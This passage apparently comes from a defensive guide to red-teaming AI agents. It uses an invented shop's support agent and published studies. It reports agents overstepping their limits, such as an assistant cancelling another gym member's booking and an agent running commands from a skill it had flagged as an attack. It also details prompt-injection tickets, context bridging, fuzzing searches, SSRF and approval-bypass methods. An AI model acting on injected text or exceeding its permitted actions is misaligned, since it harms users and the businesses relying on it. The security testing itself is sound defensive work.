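A failed attack can stop at several points. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) divides an attack into retrieval of the hostile text, getting past a defence, calling a tool, supplying the right arguments and reaching the final outcome, and finds that some stages are considerably harder than others. The shop's testers sort their 40 black-box tickets by similar stages. The results below are invented.

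| Where the attempt ended | Tickets | What the trace contains | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction never reached the model | 6 | A long ticket, cut off before the hostile part | Put the instruction near the start |
| The model requested no forbidden lookup | 20 | The whole ticket, then an ordinary reply | Try another pretext |
| The lookup failed | 7 | A name or order number where the tool needed a customer number | Supply the customer number |
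| The record did not leave the shop | 4 | The other customer's record, but no email to the outside mailbox | State the destination more clearly |
| The attack succeeded | 3 | The lookup, the record and the email | Repeat it with a second customer |

The observed success rate of 7.5% is the product of the success rates at four stages. The hostile text reached the model in 34 of 40 attempts. The model requested a forbidden lookup in 14 of those 34, the lookup returned a record in 7 of those 14, and the record reached the outside mailbox in 3 of those 7:

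34/40 × 14/34 × 7/14 × 3/7 = 3/40

The model therefore followed at least part of the hostile instruction in 14 of 40 attempts, or 35%. Many of the attempts failed for reasons other than the model's resistance. If the testers shorten the long tickets and always give a valid customer number, the first and third rates should rise to about 100%. If the other two rates stay the same, the expected success rate becomes 14/34 × 3/7, or about 18%, which is 7 tickets in 40. This is only a forecast, because the new wording can change those two rates as well.

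Traces can also save testers from rerunning the whole task for each new attempt. If the agent takes a dozen steps before it reads the hostile text, testers can restore the recorded conversation at that point, insert a new version of the text and run only what follows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, describes tests of this kind by Gray Swan with 85 recorded runs of coding agents and personal assistants. The report warns that replaying a run on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. Replay also doesn't test whether the agent would have reached the hostile text, so any ticket that works in replay needs a complete run before the testers count it.

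The shop's testers now write 40 new short tickets, with valid customer numbers and pretexts based on the system prompt. In 18 of the 40 attempts, the other customer's order reaches the outside mailbox. This observed rate of 45% (exact 95% confidence interval about 29% to 62%) is well above the black-box result. If tries were independent, an attacker with tickets this good would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

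Some of the increase may have come from practice rather than the documents, because the testers had already tried 40 tickets and seen which three worked. A fairer comparison would give a second group the same practice and number of days, but no inside material.

### Tool calls as feedback in VeriGrey

Fuzzers for ordinary software often record which branches of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new ones. This works badly for agents, because much the same code runs whichever tool the model requests. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, use the sequence of tool calls instead. They wrap each tool in a small function that logs the call and its arguments, then runs the tool as usual. The search proceeds as follows:

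1. Write one hostile text for each of the attacker's goals, using a standard template. Run the agent on an ordinary user's task with each text in place, and record the tool calls.
2. Choose a text from the collection and decide how many variants to make. It earns one variant for using a new tool, one for a new transition between two tools and one for a new overall sequence.
3. Have a helper model write each variant. It sees the old text, the tool calls that followed, the attacker's goal and a guess at the user's task.
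4. Run the agent again. If the attack succeeds, save it as a finding. If it fails but the tool sequence is new, add the variant to the collection.
5. Return to the second step until no runs remain.

Suppose every ticket so far has led the shop's agent to read the ticket and reply, but a new ticket makes it look up an order before replying. Nothing has leaked, so a black-box search would count it as another failure. VeriGrey would keep this ticket and make three variants, since the tool, the transition and the sequence are all new.

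The helper model also uses context bridging, Zhang and colleagues' term for presenting the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. If the agent stayed on its task, the helper tries to strengthen that connection. If the agent tried to comply and failed, the helper adds more detailed instructions.

The researchers wanted to compare this with AgentVigil, the black-box fuzzer described earlier, but its code wasn't public at the time, so they built a substitute. It kept every variant it produced and altered each one once, regardless of how promising it was. It had no access to tool calls and did not use context bridging.

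Both methods attacked agents in AgentDojo. They ran a separate search for each of the 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 attacker goals and at most 100 agent runs per search. The table gives the average share of goals that each method achieved at least once.

| Model behind the agent | Black-box substitute | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
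| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

These figures aren't rates per attempt, and newer models have since replaced all three. More importantly, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of inside knowledge, because VeriGrey also wrote more persuasive texts. With GPT-4.1, the result fell from 70.7% to 59.6% when Zhang and colleagues switched off the tool-call feedback, and to 44.0% when they kept the feedback but removed context bridging.

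Context bridging requires only a guess at what the user wants, which an outsider can make. For example, a shop's customers are likely to ask about parcels. The tool calls therefore account for roughly 11 of the 33 percentage points. SIRAJ's attacking model gained somewhat less from reading whole traces. Feedback mattered more for AgentDojo's hardest goals, which usually take several steps. VeriGrey's success rate on those goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6% without feedback.

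The same study shows that a weak test can make a defence look more effective than it is. On a third of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues added a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call. It cut the black-box result from 41.2% to 17.4%, but it cut VeriGrey's result only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A different defence, which let the agent use only the tools its task required, cut VeriGrey's result to 17.4%.

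On Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals and the black-box substitute achieved six. The three extra attacks exploited the agent's command-line tool, which was not restricted to the project's folder as many of its other tools were. In the attempts to steal login keys, the agent twice accepted the hostile instructions but failed to carry them out. It tried a new command each time, and a later attempt worked.

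Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install add-ons called skills from a public registry. They chose ten malicious skills, only one of which worked as published. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with up to 20 runs for each, all ten worked against Kimi K2.5, nine against Claude Opus 4.6 and eight against GPT-5.2. This test had no black-box comparison. In one trace, the agent identified a skill as a likely attack but kept running its commands, a failure that training the model to recognise attacks would not have fixed.

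### Knowledge that adds little

Some inside information helps attackers less than one might expect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared attackers who all knew the agent's tools and prompt format. Some also knew the exact task the user would set, while others had only example tasks and had to write an injection that would work across them.

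In AgentDojo, attackers who knew the exact task succeeded 44.6% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and attackers who did not know it succeeded 45.2% of the time. Against GPT-5, the rates were 4.5% and 4.7%. Attacks written without knowing the task worked at least once on 30% of the test cases for GPT-5, compared with about 14% for task-specific attacks. However, the more general attacks depended on knowing what kind of work the agent does. None of them succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel-booking setting, from which the attackers had seen no examples.

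Hofer and colleagues suggest that details may be unnecessary because the agent's input already contains its tool definitions and much of the information an attack needs. The injection only has to redirect the model. A ticket at the shop doesn't need to name the lookup tool, because the agent already has the name. The testers gain more from learning that the tool will return anyone's orders, because they then know what to ask for.

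The attacker's ability had a much larger effect in the same experiments. When Hofer and colleagues used the weaker GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the injections, the success rate of the general attacks on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

Access to the model's weights didn't help either. A method that used gradients to choose its attack text reached 24.1% on Qwen3-4B, and in a smaller trial, choosing at random worked about as well as using gradients. A gray-box team probably loses little by not having the weights.

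### The exploit chain in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI worked with CAISI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and use a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand the architecture. The team later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two conventional software flaws. At first it thought that nobody could exploit them, because the product's other security measures blocked the way. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, its term for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. This produced an exploit chain, a sequence of weaknesses that together allow something none of them allows alone. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could access in that session and impersonated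 the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

The chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

The case is a good reason to keep findings that look harmless. A flaw that only a trusted component can reach may become exploitable once an outsider can direct the agent, as with the shop's stock-control panel. The team should list such flaws and check whether any of the agent's tools could let an outsider reach them. This work benefits from expertise in both web security and language models, because a tester who knows only web security might close the finding too early and one who knows only language models might never find it. OpenAI attributes the result partly to CAISI's having both.

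It is less clear how much the early access contributed, because OpenAI doesn't say what the team learned from it or whether outsiders could have found the same chain. The company is also describing its own product. Conventional flaws can combine with agents in other ways. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports that Zenity Labs found a flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Builder that allowed cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. A single phishing message could have led an employee to launch a hidden agent under the attacker's control.

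### Access that real attackers do not have

OpenAI gave UK AISI much deeper access to test whether users could misuse its models, rather than whether strangers could hijack an agent. From May 2025, the institute looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI provided unreleased versions of those safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning text of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off selected protections so that the institute could test parts of the system separately.

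UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described how the configuration of the whole product let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI tested its fixes by having the institute attack again, and the two met about once a week.

OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the institute's internal tools and information, or its protection from account bans. These advantages made the search more efficient, and some of the failures would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. Towards the end, developing an attack that worked across the full system triggered many moderation flags, so OpenAI expects that it would have noticed and banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

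The shop faces the same problem if it exempts the testers' accounts from fraud blocking. The testers can then make all 40 attempts, but their success rate doesn't reflect a control that might have stopped an attacker after five. The fraud system should still record when it would have blocked an account, so that the testers can report how many successes came before that point.

### Using the agent to test itself

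CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An agent has access to its tool definitions and can try things out, so it can sometimes find an attack route that the testers haven't considered.

The law firm ZwillGen describes a method for gray-box testing in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026). Its testers first map the agent's tools and permissions. They then give the agent an objective without saying how to reach it, block the obvious route, and watch whether it asks for help, stops, or looks for another way. The firm says that agents repeatedly developed intermediate steps nobody had requested, and that their tools often allowed more than the product team intended. It gives no figures, so these are practitioners' impressions.

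ZwillGen illustrates the behaviour with a news story from Australia that involved no attacker. A gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class that was full. The assistant tried a cancellation function on another member's place in the queue, and this moved its user up one spot.

At the shop, a tester might ask the agent in the test copy to find the order of a customer who has forgotten her customer number. The trace would show whether the agent gives up, asks a colleague or starts trying numbers in sequence. If it tries numbers in sequence, the testers have found a new way to search the database, and an attacker may be able to trigger that search with a ticket that simply describes a forgetful customer.

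The agent's proposals are still hypotheses, though testers can now check any tool it mentions against the definitions. If the agent takes an action for a tester, that doesn't prove a stranger's ticket could trigger the same action, because the tester's request came through a more trusted channel. Testers therefore need to test each proposed route again from the outsider's position. ZwillGen recommends keeping the agent's plans and changes of strategy as evidence, along with prompts, tool calls, timestamps and logs.

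### How much of this an outsider could learn

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links gray-box attackers to shared development, software supply chains and compromised insiders with limited authority. For the shop, such an attacker could be a contractor who once worked on the agent or a supplier with access to its logs. But outsiders can learn some of the same facts by asking the agent.

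Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) compares general and informed attacks on a financial assistant that the security company had built for its own research. A scan with a general attack library gave the assistant a risk score of 11 out of 100. A second scan first questioned the assistant and, through conversation alone, extracted the names of its four tools, its database structure and the fact that its content filter blocked exactly three keywords. Attacks based on this information raised the score to 71.

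One of these attacks succeeded on the fifth attempt. The assistant, which could send commands directly to its database, changed the balances of 88 wallets and reported moving $440,000. The company says logs confirm the changes. Another attack obtained three other users' financial records.

The scores are weak evidence. Palo Alto Networks invented the scale, built the target and sells the scanner, and it doesn't explain how it calculates the score. It also attributes the difference to both persistent, adaptive attempts and knowledge of the system, so the two scans differed in more than one respect. The general library had already found some of the same openings, extracting the system prompt every time and tool details in about half its attempts. The scanner's progress is more informative than the scores, because it started with only an outsider's access and ended with much of what a gray-box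 tester receives.

System prompts can leak in the same way. *Just Ask* (2026) studies an attacker who knows only that a language model is behind a chat interface. The paper judges whether an extracted prompt is genuine by checking whether repeated attempts produce the same text and whether different methods agree. The shop's team can check more reliably by comparing whatever the black-box testers extract with the real prompt.

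Hofer and colleagues assume that attackers know the system's design. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This assumption is sensible for tool definitions, since an attacker can keep using what a single leak reveals. It fits traces less well. An outsider who has learned how the lookup tool works still can't see where each new ticket stopped, unless the product displays its tool calls.

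The testers should therefore record what inside information each of the 18 successful tickets depended on, then check whether someone with only a customer's account can obtain it. A ticket may need only another customer's number. If the shop numbers its customers in order, any customer can work out another's number from their own, so the success rate for that ticket applies to outsiders too, and hiding the tool definition would protect very little. If the lookup service instead returned only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, knowing the definition would no longer help an attacker reach other customers' orders.

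## White-box testing: reviewing the agent's source code

During gray-box testing, 18 of 40 tickets leaked another customer's order, and one direct call showed that the lookup tool accepts any customer's number. The testers at the fictional shop still don't know where the missing check belongs, or whether anything besides the system prompt limits refunds. For white-box testing, they receive the agent's source code and full configuration, which they read alongside the traces.

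Reading the code can settle questions that attacks leave open. By the earlier arithmetic, even 299 failed tickets in a row are compatible with a success rate of 1%. A reviewer can often see within minutes whether the lookup function compares the customer number with the account behind the ticket. If it did, that check would apply to every ticket, however persuasive its wording.

### The reading order

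The order in the table is practical and doesn't come from a published standard. The first four stops follow a request from the customer's text to the tool that acts on it.

| Stop | Question for the reviewer | Answer at the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | Whose text enters the model's input, and does the code cut or label it? | The sender's name, the subject and the start of the ticket, with no label |
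| User identity | Where does the requester's verified identity enter a tool call? | Nowhere |
| Authorisation | Does code check that this person may do this, or does only the prompt ask? | Only the prompt asks |
| Harmful operations | Can the model's output reach a shell, a database, a web request, a payment or an email? | All except a shell |
| Approval | What exactly does a person approve, and what enforces the decision? | There is no approval step |
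| Secrets | Which keys can the program read, and can they enter the model's input or the traces? | Keys for orders, mail and refunds, all in one program |
| Memory | What can a later run read, and who wrote it? | Old tickets and delivery notes |
| Third-party tool servers | Who maintains them, and which version is running? | None |

At the sixth stop, the reviewer searches the code, settings, system prompt and stored traces for passwords and access keys. The system prompt is a particularly bad place for a key because outsiders can sometimes extract the prompt through conversation. Outsiders can also read keys left in published code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes leaked credentials in servers that use this tool-connection standard (MCP). The researchers sent a list of them to mcp.so, a public directory of MCP servers, and received no response.

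The same researchers' scanner could not correctly extract tools that a program adds in a loop at startup. A reviewer can avoid this problem by starting the agent in the test copy, printing its actual list of tools, and comparing that list with the code.

### The shop's code

This invented code is a shortened version of the shop's agent, without the ticket-reading tool and the logging.

```python
RULES = "Discuss only this customer's orders. Never refund more than $200."

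def run_agent(ticket):
    text = f"{ticket.sender_name}: {ticket.subject}\n{ticket.body[:4000]}"
    messages = [system(RULES), user(text)]
    for step in range(30):
        reply = model(messages, tools=TOOLS)
        if reply.tool_call is None:
            return
        name, args = reply.tool_call
        result = TOOLS[name](**args)
        messages += [reply, tool_result(result)]

def look_up_orders(customer_number):
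    return orders_db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", [customer_number])

def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)

def fetch_page(url):
    return requests.get(url).text

def send_email(to, subject, body):
    return mail.send(to, subject, body)
```

The first function is the loop that runs the agent. It builds the model's input, calls the model, runs whatever tool the model selects with whatever arguments it supplies, and adds the result to the input.

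This loop passes only the first 4,000 characters of a ticket's body to the model, so the hostile part of six long black-box tickets never reached it. The loop also settles two of the threat model's open questions. The mail tool accepts any address, and the only cap on lookups is the limit of 30 tool calls per run. One ticket could cause at most 29 lookups and one email containing the results. If the shop has 10,000 customers, stealing everyone's orders would take at least 345 successful tickets. An attacker could automate that, unless the fraud system blocked the accounts first.

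A missing cap on resource use can itself be a flaw. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that 16 of 20 popular open-source agents had flaws, 36 in total, that could let a user make the agent exhaust its resources.

Three of the tools contain the shop's most serious flaws. The lookup function takes the customer number from the model. The surrounding software has a record of which account filed the ticket but never passes it to the function, so the function can't check the number against that account.

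The $200 refund limit appears only in `RULES`, which is text for the model. The reviewer follows `payments.refund` into the shop's payment library and finds that it forwards the amount unchanged. The shop's account with its payment company could still have a limit that the code wouldn't show, so the reviewer also checks the account settings and finds no limit there.

The page fetcher opens any address, including that of the internal stock-control panel.

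### Taint analysis for an agent

Taint analysis is a way to find places where untrusted data reaches an operation that could do harm. Analysts call the untrusted inputs sources and the harmful operations sinks. A sanitiser is code between the two that rejects dangerous values or makes them harmless.

In an ordinary web application, the sources of untrusted data are mostly things a user submits, such as form fields. In an agent, the model sits between the input and the tool, and no analyser can reliably predict which tool call a sentence will cause. The reviewer therefore treats everything the model writes as possibly chosen by an attacker. Every argument in a tool call is a source, and so is every tool result, because it goes back into the model's input and can influence the next call.

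For the page fetcher, the analysis goes as follows:

1. Start with `url`, an argument that the model supplied.
2. Follow it to `requests.get`, which sends a web request from the shop's own server.
3. Look for a check between the two. There is none.
4. Work out what an attacker could do with this. The agent can read an internal page, and the page's text then enters the model's input, from which the model can copy it into an email.

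The same steps apply to the other tools.

| Data from the model | Operation it reaches | Check on the way | Would a standard scan report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer number | Database query | Prevents database injection, but doesn't check ownership | Probably not |
| Refund amount | Payment | None | Probably not |
| Page address | Web request | None | Probably |
| Email recipient and text | Outgoing email | None | Probably not |

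The lookup's `%s` placeholder prevents SQL injection, so a scanner that looks for that flaw would correctly pass this line, even though the line returns anyone's orders. The refund and email functions are the shop's own, so a general-purpose scanner has no rules that identify them as moving money or releasing data. The reviewer has to add them as sinks and define the check that each one needs. The feared outcomes in the threat model are a good starting point for the list of sinks.

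A scanner may also fail to connect the loop with the tools, because the line `TOOLS[name](**args)` chooses the function while the program is running. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts its analysis at the parameters of each tool function. Its analyser reports only paths that reach a shell command, a web request or a file operation without a suitable check, such as validation of the web address.

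### Code analysis alone, and AgentFuzz

Early work on these flaws focused on remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine. The tool LLMSmith traced function calls from an application's public interface to functions that execute code. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023), an early version of the LLMSmith work reported 13 flaws in six frameworks for building LLM applications. It also found 17 of 51 tested applications vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution. The later published version reported 20 flaws in 11 frameworks.

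In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran LLMSmith on 20 popular open-source agents. The tool found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. In many of the false alarms, users couldn't control the value that reached the dangerous function, or the developers had written a check that the tool didn't recognise. LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws, 16 because its list of dangerous functions was too short and 9 because of indirect calls like the one in the shop's loop.

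AgentFuzz starts with code analysis, then runs the agent to test the suspected path. It locates each dangerous operation and the functions that lead to it. A language model uses the names of those functions to write an ordinary request that should make the agent call them. AgentFuzz runs the request and measures how close execution came to the operation. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz changes the purpose of the request. If a condition in the code stopped execution from reaching the operation, it changes the argument. Once a request reaches the operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether that value reaches it too.

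AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the 20 agents' code called a dangerous function, for up to five minutes each. It found 34 flaws in 14 agents and raised no false alarms. Liu and colleagues then checked by hand that attackers could exploit all 34. In 14 cases they first had to get round the model's refusals or the restrictions in the system prompt, and in five they had to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so the number of refusals would probably be different today.

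The absence of false alarms is convincing because AgentFuzz observed each test value arriving. The number of missed flaws is much less certain. The paper reports that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 known flaws, but that list consists almost entirely of AgentFuzz's own findings. The researchers also read the code at 83 randomly chosen places that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real flaw. At that rate, the nearly 800 such places would contain about ten, though an estimate based on a single case is very rough.

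In the missed flaw, an agent called Devika stored the attacker's text during one interaction, and the text reached the dangerous operation only during the next. The shop's stored tickets and delivery notes could also carry an attacker's text into a later interaction, so the reviewer needs to treat everything the agent reads back from storage as a new source.

### Authorisation in code and authorisation in prompts

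Liu and colleagues observed that agent developers often use prompts to prevent actions that code could have prevented. For example, the prompt for Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent told the model to reject requests with potential security risks. A prompt rule is useful for judgments that are hard to define, such as whether an email sounds rude. It is a poor way to decide who may read an order, since the shop already has the facts to decide this exactly.

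A shop chatbot had almost the same flaw as the invented agent. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) recounts the case, which Sumit Shah had described publicly the year before. The chatbot took an order number from the conversation and looked it up without checking whose order it was. The numbers were predictable, so an outsider could request one after another and get other customers' email and delivery addresses. The account comes from one person, but the cause is simple and plausible.

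Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tested restricting a page fetcher through the prompt alone. They built a concert-information site whose assistant could open web addresses. The same machine ran an administrative service that outsiders could not reach directly. In April 2026 they tested the site with seven models, making ten attempts at each kind of attack. Without restrictions, at least one attack typed into the chat worked against each of five models. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, refused every time.

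The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, which stopped all the attacks typed into the chat. They also planted a customer review falsely claiming that the list now included the administrative service. Six of the models resisted it, but Llama 3.3 70B opened the forbidden address in all ten attempts.

Without the list, the same model had done so in six of ten. The ten attempts with the list show that a clear written rule can fail completely against planted text, but they are too few, and too closely connected within a single conversation, to show that the list made the model worse. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a shop with a newer one might never see this failure, but it would still be relying on the model's behaviour for something that a few lines of code can guarantee.

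Ajayi says that auditors must not present prompt instructions as a substitute for access control. At the invented shop, access control for orders and refunds could look like this:

```python
def look_up_orders(run):
    return orders_db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", [run.account_number])

def issue_refund(run, order_id, amount):
    order = find_order(order_id, owner=run.account_number)
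    if order is None or amount <= 0 or order.refunded + amount > 200:
        raise NotAllowed
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The software sets `run.account_number` from the customer's login, and the model cannot change it. The model can still request orders, but it can no longer choose which customer's orders it gets. The refund function adds earlier refunds to the new amount, so two refunds of $150 on one order would exceed the limit.

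The login matters because anyone can write any name on a ticket. If the software identified customers by the sender's name, the new check would compare one piece of attacker-written text with another. A ticket from someone without an account should not give access to any orders.

The code should restrict the page fetcher to a list of the couriers' domains. It should also look up the network address behind each domain, reject internal addresses, and repeat both checks after every redirect, because a permitted page can forward the request elsewhere. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking internal destinations in the network as well, which would stop the request even if the code had a gap. The list would also limit the attack in the threat model's second hypothesis, since stolen data in a URL could then reach only a courier.

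### Approval steps and pre-approved commands

Some agents ask a person to approve risky actions. Coding agents, for example, often need approval to run any system command that isn't on a list of safe ones. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes how the company's testers bypassed this step in three popular, unnamed agents and could run code of their choice in each.

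This happened because the agents approved commands without properly checking their arguments. Common programs for searching files or managing code have options that write a file or start another program. The first agent let the model use any option of a pre-approved command. The second blocked some dangerous options but overlooked others. The third used a safer design, with a separate function for each tool, but the function placed the model's text where the program could read it as an option.

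Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main defence, so that any command that gets through can do little damage. Where a sandbox isn't possible, it recommends giving each tool its own function that validates the input and puts a separator before it, so that the program treats everything after the separator as plain data. It also recommends much shorter lists of safe commands. The company believes the problem is common, but three selected products can't show how common it is.

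Trail of Bits suggests that testers with source code start with the commands the agent is allowed to run and how it runs them. For an agent that can run commands, this would come before the first item in the table above.

The shop's agent runs no commands, but the shop might require staff to approve any refund above $200. The reviewer would then check where the approval comes from. If `approved` is an argument in the tool call, the model sets it, and a ticket that claims a supervisor's consent may be enough to get the refund approved. The approval should come from a separate staff login and apply to one order and one amount. The code should also check the order and amount against the approval just before it pays, in case the model has changed them.

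### Tool servers written by other people

The shop wrote all its own tools, but it could replace the page fetcher with a courier company's tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through MCP. The reviewer would then have to examine somebody else's code as well.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examines 24 MCP flaws recorded in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, up to February 2026. It attributes 18 to insufficient input checks and four to inadequate access control. Eleven were in servers, eight in the client programs that connect to them, and five in shared programming libraries, so a review that covers only the server would miss some of them.

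Two of the flaws they describe were in Anthropic's server for Git, a system for managing versions of code. The server passed arguments to Git commands without making them safe, and it didn't properly confine the agent to the permitted code repository. Anthropic fixed both in version 2025.12.17. To find known flaws like these, the reviewer only has to compare the installed version with the published advisories.

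The catalogue covers reported flaws in published software, so a missing ownership check in one company's private agent would never appear there. The ratio of 18 to four therefore doesn't mean that input checks deserve most of the reviewer's time.

Three larger studies show how much the method affects the result. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises the first, by Hasan and colleagues. Sun and colleagues ran the second with their VIPER-MCP tool. The third, *Exposed by Design* (2026), tested live servers on the internet.

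| Study | What it examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Code analysis | 7.2% had general security flaws, and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 open-source server projects | Code analysis, then attacks through an agent on a running copy | 106 previously unknown flaws, all confirmed |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers | Testing the running server | 68 flaws registered as security advisories |

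Sun and colleagues confirmed roughly one flaw for every 376 projects, a far lower rate than Hasan and colleagues' 7.2%. But Sun's team looked for only three kinds of flaw and counted only those that an agent could trigger with a visible effect. Neither figure is a good estimate of the chance that a particular server is unsafe.

VIPER-MCP's speed and accuracy are more useful to the shop. It takes about 15 minutes per server. On 130 servers with known flaws, it missed 7.7%, while two existing scanners missed 63.8% and 73.1%. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because Sun and colleagues had used it to find 67 of the flawed servers. If all ten misses were among the other 63, it missed about 16% of those, still a much lower rate than either scanner's. VIPER-MCP doesn't look for authorisation flaws, so it would not have found the problem in the shop's order lookup.

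A server can also be malicious. Trail of Bits found that instructions hidden in a tool's description can influence the model before the agent uses any tool. The reviewer should read the descriptions as well as the code, save the approved text, and have the software reject later changes until someone has read them.

Maintenance matters too, because an abandoned server is unlikely to receive fixes. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned.

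AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how a hostile library can take control of the coding agent reviewing it, so reviewers who give unfamiliar code to an agent should run that agent in isolation.

### Confirming a suspected path

A path in the code shows what a tool call would do, but not whether the model will make that call. Sun and colleagues saw models change harmful arguments before passing them on. In one case, the attack needed a malformed project number, and the model kept replacing it with a normal one. In another, the model removed punctuation the attack depended on. VIPER-MCP needed five rounds of rewriting to succeed in the first case and eight in the second.

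To confirm a suspected flaw, the shop's testers can first call the tool function directly, without the model. They request a $201 refund in the test copy and check whether it appears in the test ledger. One attempt is usually enough, because ordinary code returns the same result each time. For the page fetcher, they put a harmless page containing a marker string on the test network and check whether the tool returns the string.

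Next, they try to trigger the same call from outside with a ticket. This step involves the model, so they need to repeat it and measure the success rate. Ajayi advises testers to treat a scanner's output as a candidate finding until a person has validated it.

Suppose the direct call produces a $201 refund, but none of 40 tickets does. The missing check is a confirmed flaw in the code, but the testers haven't shown that a stranger can exploit it by sending a ticket. The report should state both. The shop should still add the check, which takes a few lines, because the model may become easier to trick after its supplier's next update.

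The code may also differ from what is running. *Exposed by Design* points out that source code analysis can't reveal how a live server enforces access control or how its operator has configured it. The shop might have a correct network rule in its repository but an older one on the server. The reviewer therefore needs the deployed version and its settings, and should test at least one forbidden action against each important control.

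### Access to the model's weights

The shop's source code includes everything the shop wrote around the model, but not the model itself. If the shop ran an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, its testers could attack their own copy as often as they liked, without a supplier updating it partway through or a fraud system blocking them. An attacker could also download the same weights and practise unnoticed.

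Testers who have the model's weights can also use gradients to search for attack text, although this gained Hofer and colleagues little in the experiments described earlier. Observing the model's internal state while it processes a ticket is more promising. *PIShield* (2025) does this for defence, applying a simple classifier to the numbers that pass between the model's layers to flag input that contains an injection. It does not require retraining the model or running a second one. A red team might use a similar signal to see which failed attack tickets came closest to working.

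A tester who has the model's weights still has to run the model to find out what it does. The weights are billions of numbers, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "ignore instructions in tickets", so testers can't review them the way they can review source code.

In most engagements on hosted models, the client can't give testers the weights because the supplier keeps them private and sells access only through an online interface. Testers could practise on an open model instead, but the results may not carry over to the hosted one, as with the Qwen3 VL attacks in the Gray Swan competition.

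## The order of the phases and the time given to each

All 21 successful tickets at the invented shop, 3 in the black-box phase and 18 in the gray-box phase, depended on a single missing check in the order-lookup tool. A reviewer with the source code could have found it on the first morning. Whether the testers should have spent days attacking from outside first depends on what the shop wanted to learn and how many days of testing it had paid for.

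### Reasons to start outside

The same testers can move from black-box to white-box testing but not back, because they can't unlearn what they have read. Someone who has seen the lookup tool's definition, for example, will put a customer number in every ticket, even when trying to act like an outsider. A client who holds material back at first loses only time, but one who hands over everything on the first day must later hire someone new to get a black-box result.

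The black-box result helps show how urgent a flaw is. If the shop's black-box success rate had been close to zero, it might reasonably have scheduled the repair for the following week. But the rate was 7.5%, so a stranger who sent 20 tickets that afternoon would probably succeed at least once.

Outsiders may also look in places that the documents don't mention, while testers who start from an architecture diagram tend to test what is on it. The unprotected endpoints at McKinsey were visible from the internet, but a diagram of the platform might well have left them out.

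According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and its results match how that system behaves in practice. The shop's repository, by contrast, might contain a check that nobody has installed on the server. This is another reason to do black-box testing at some point, but it would apply equally if the testers did it last.

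Starting with black-box testing also requires testers who took no part in the threat modelling. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, defines access by the material investigators can obtain, not by their institutional role. By that standard, a shop employee who has never seen the agent's documents could do the black-box attacks, but an outside consultant who helped with the threat model could not.

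### Reasons to disclose early

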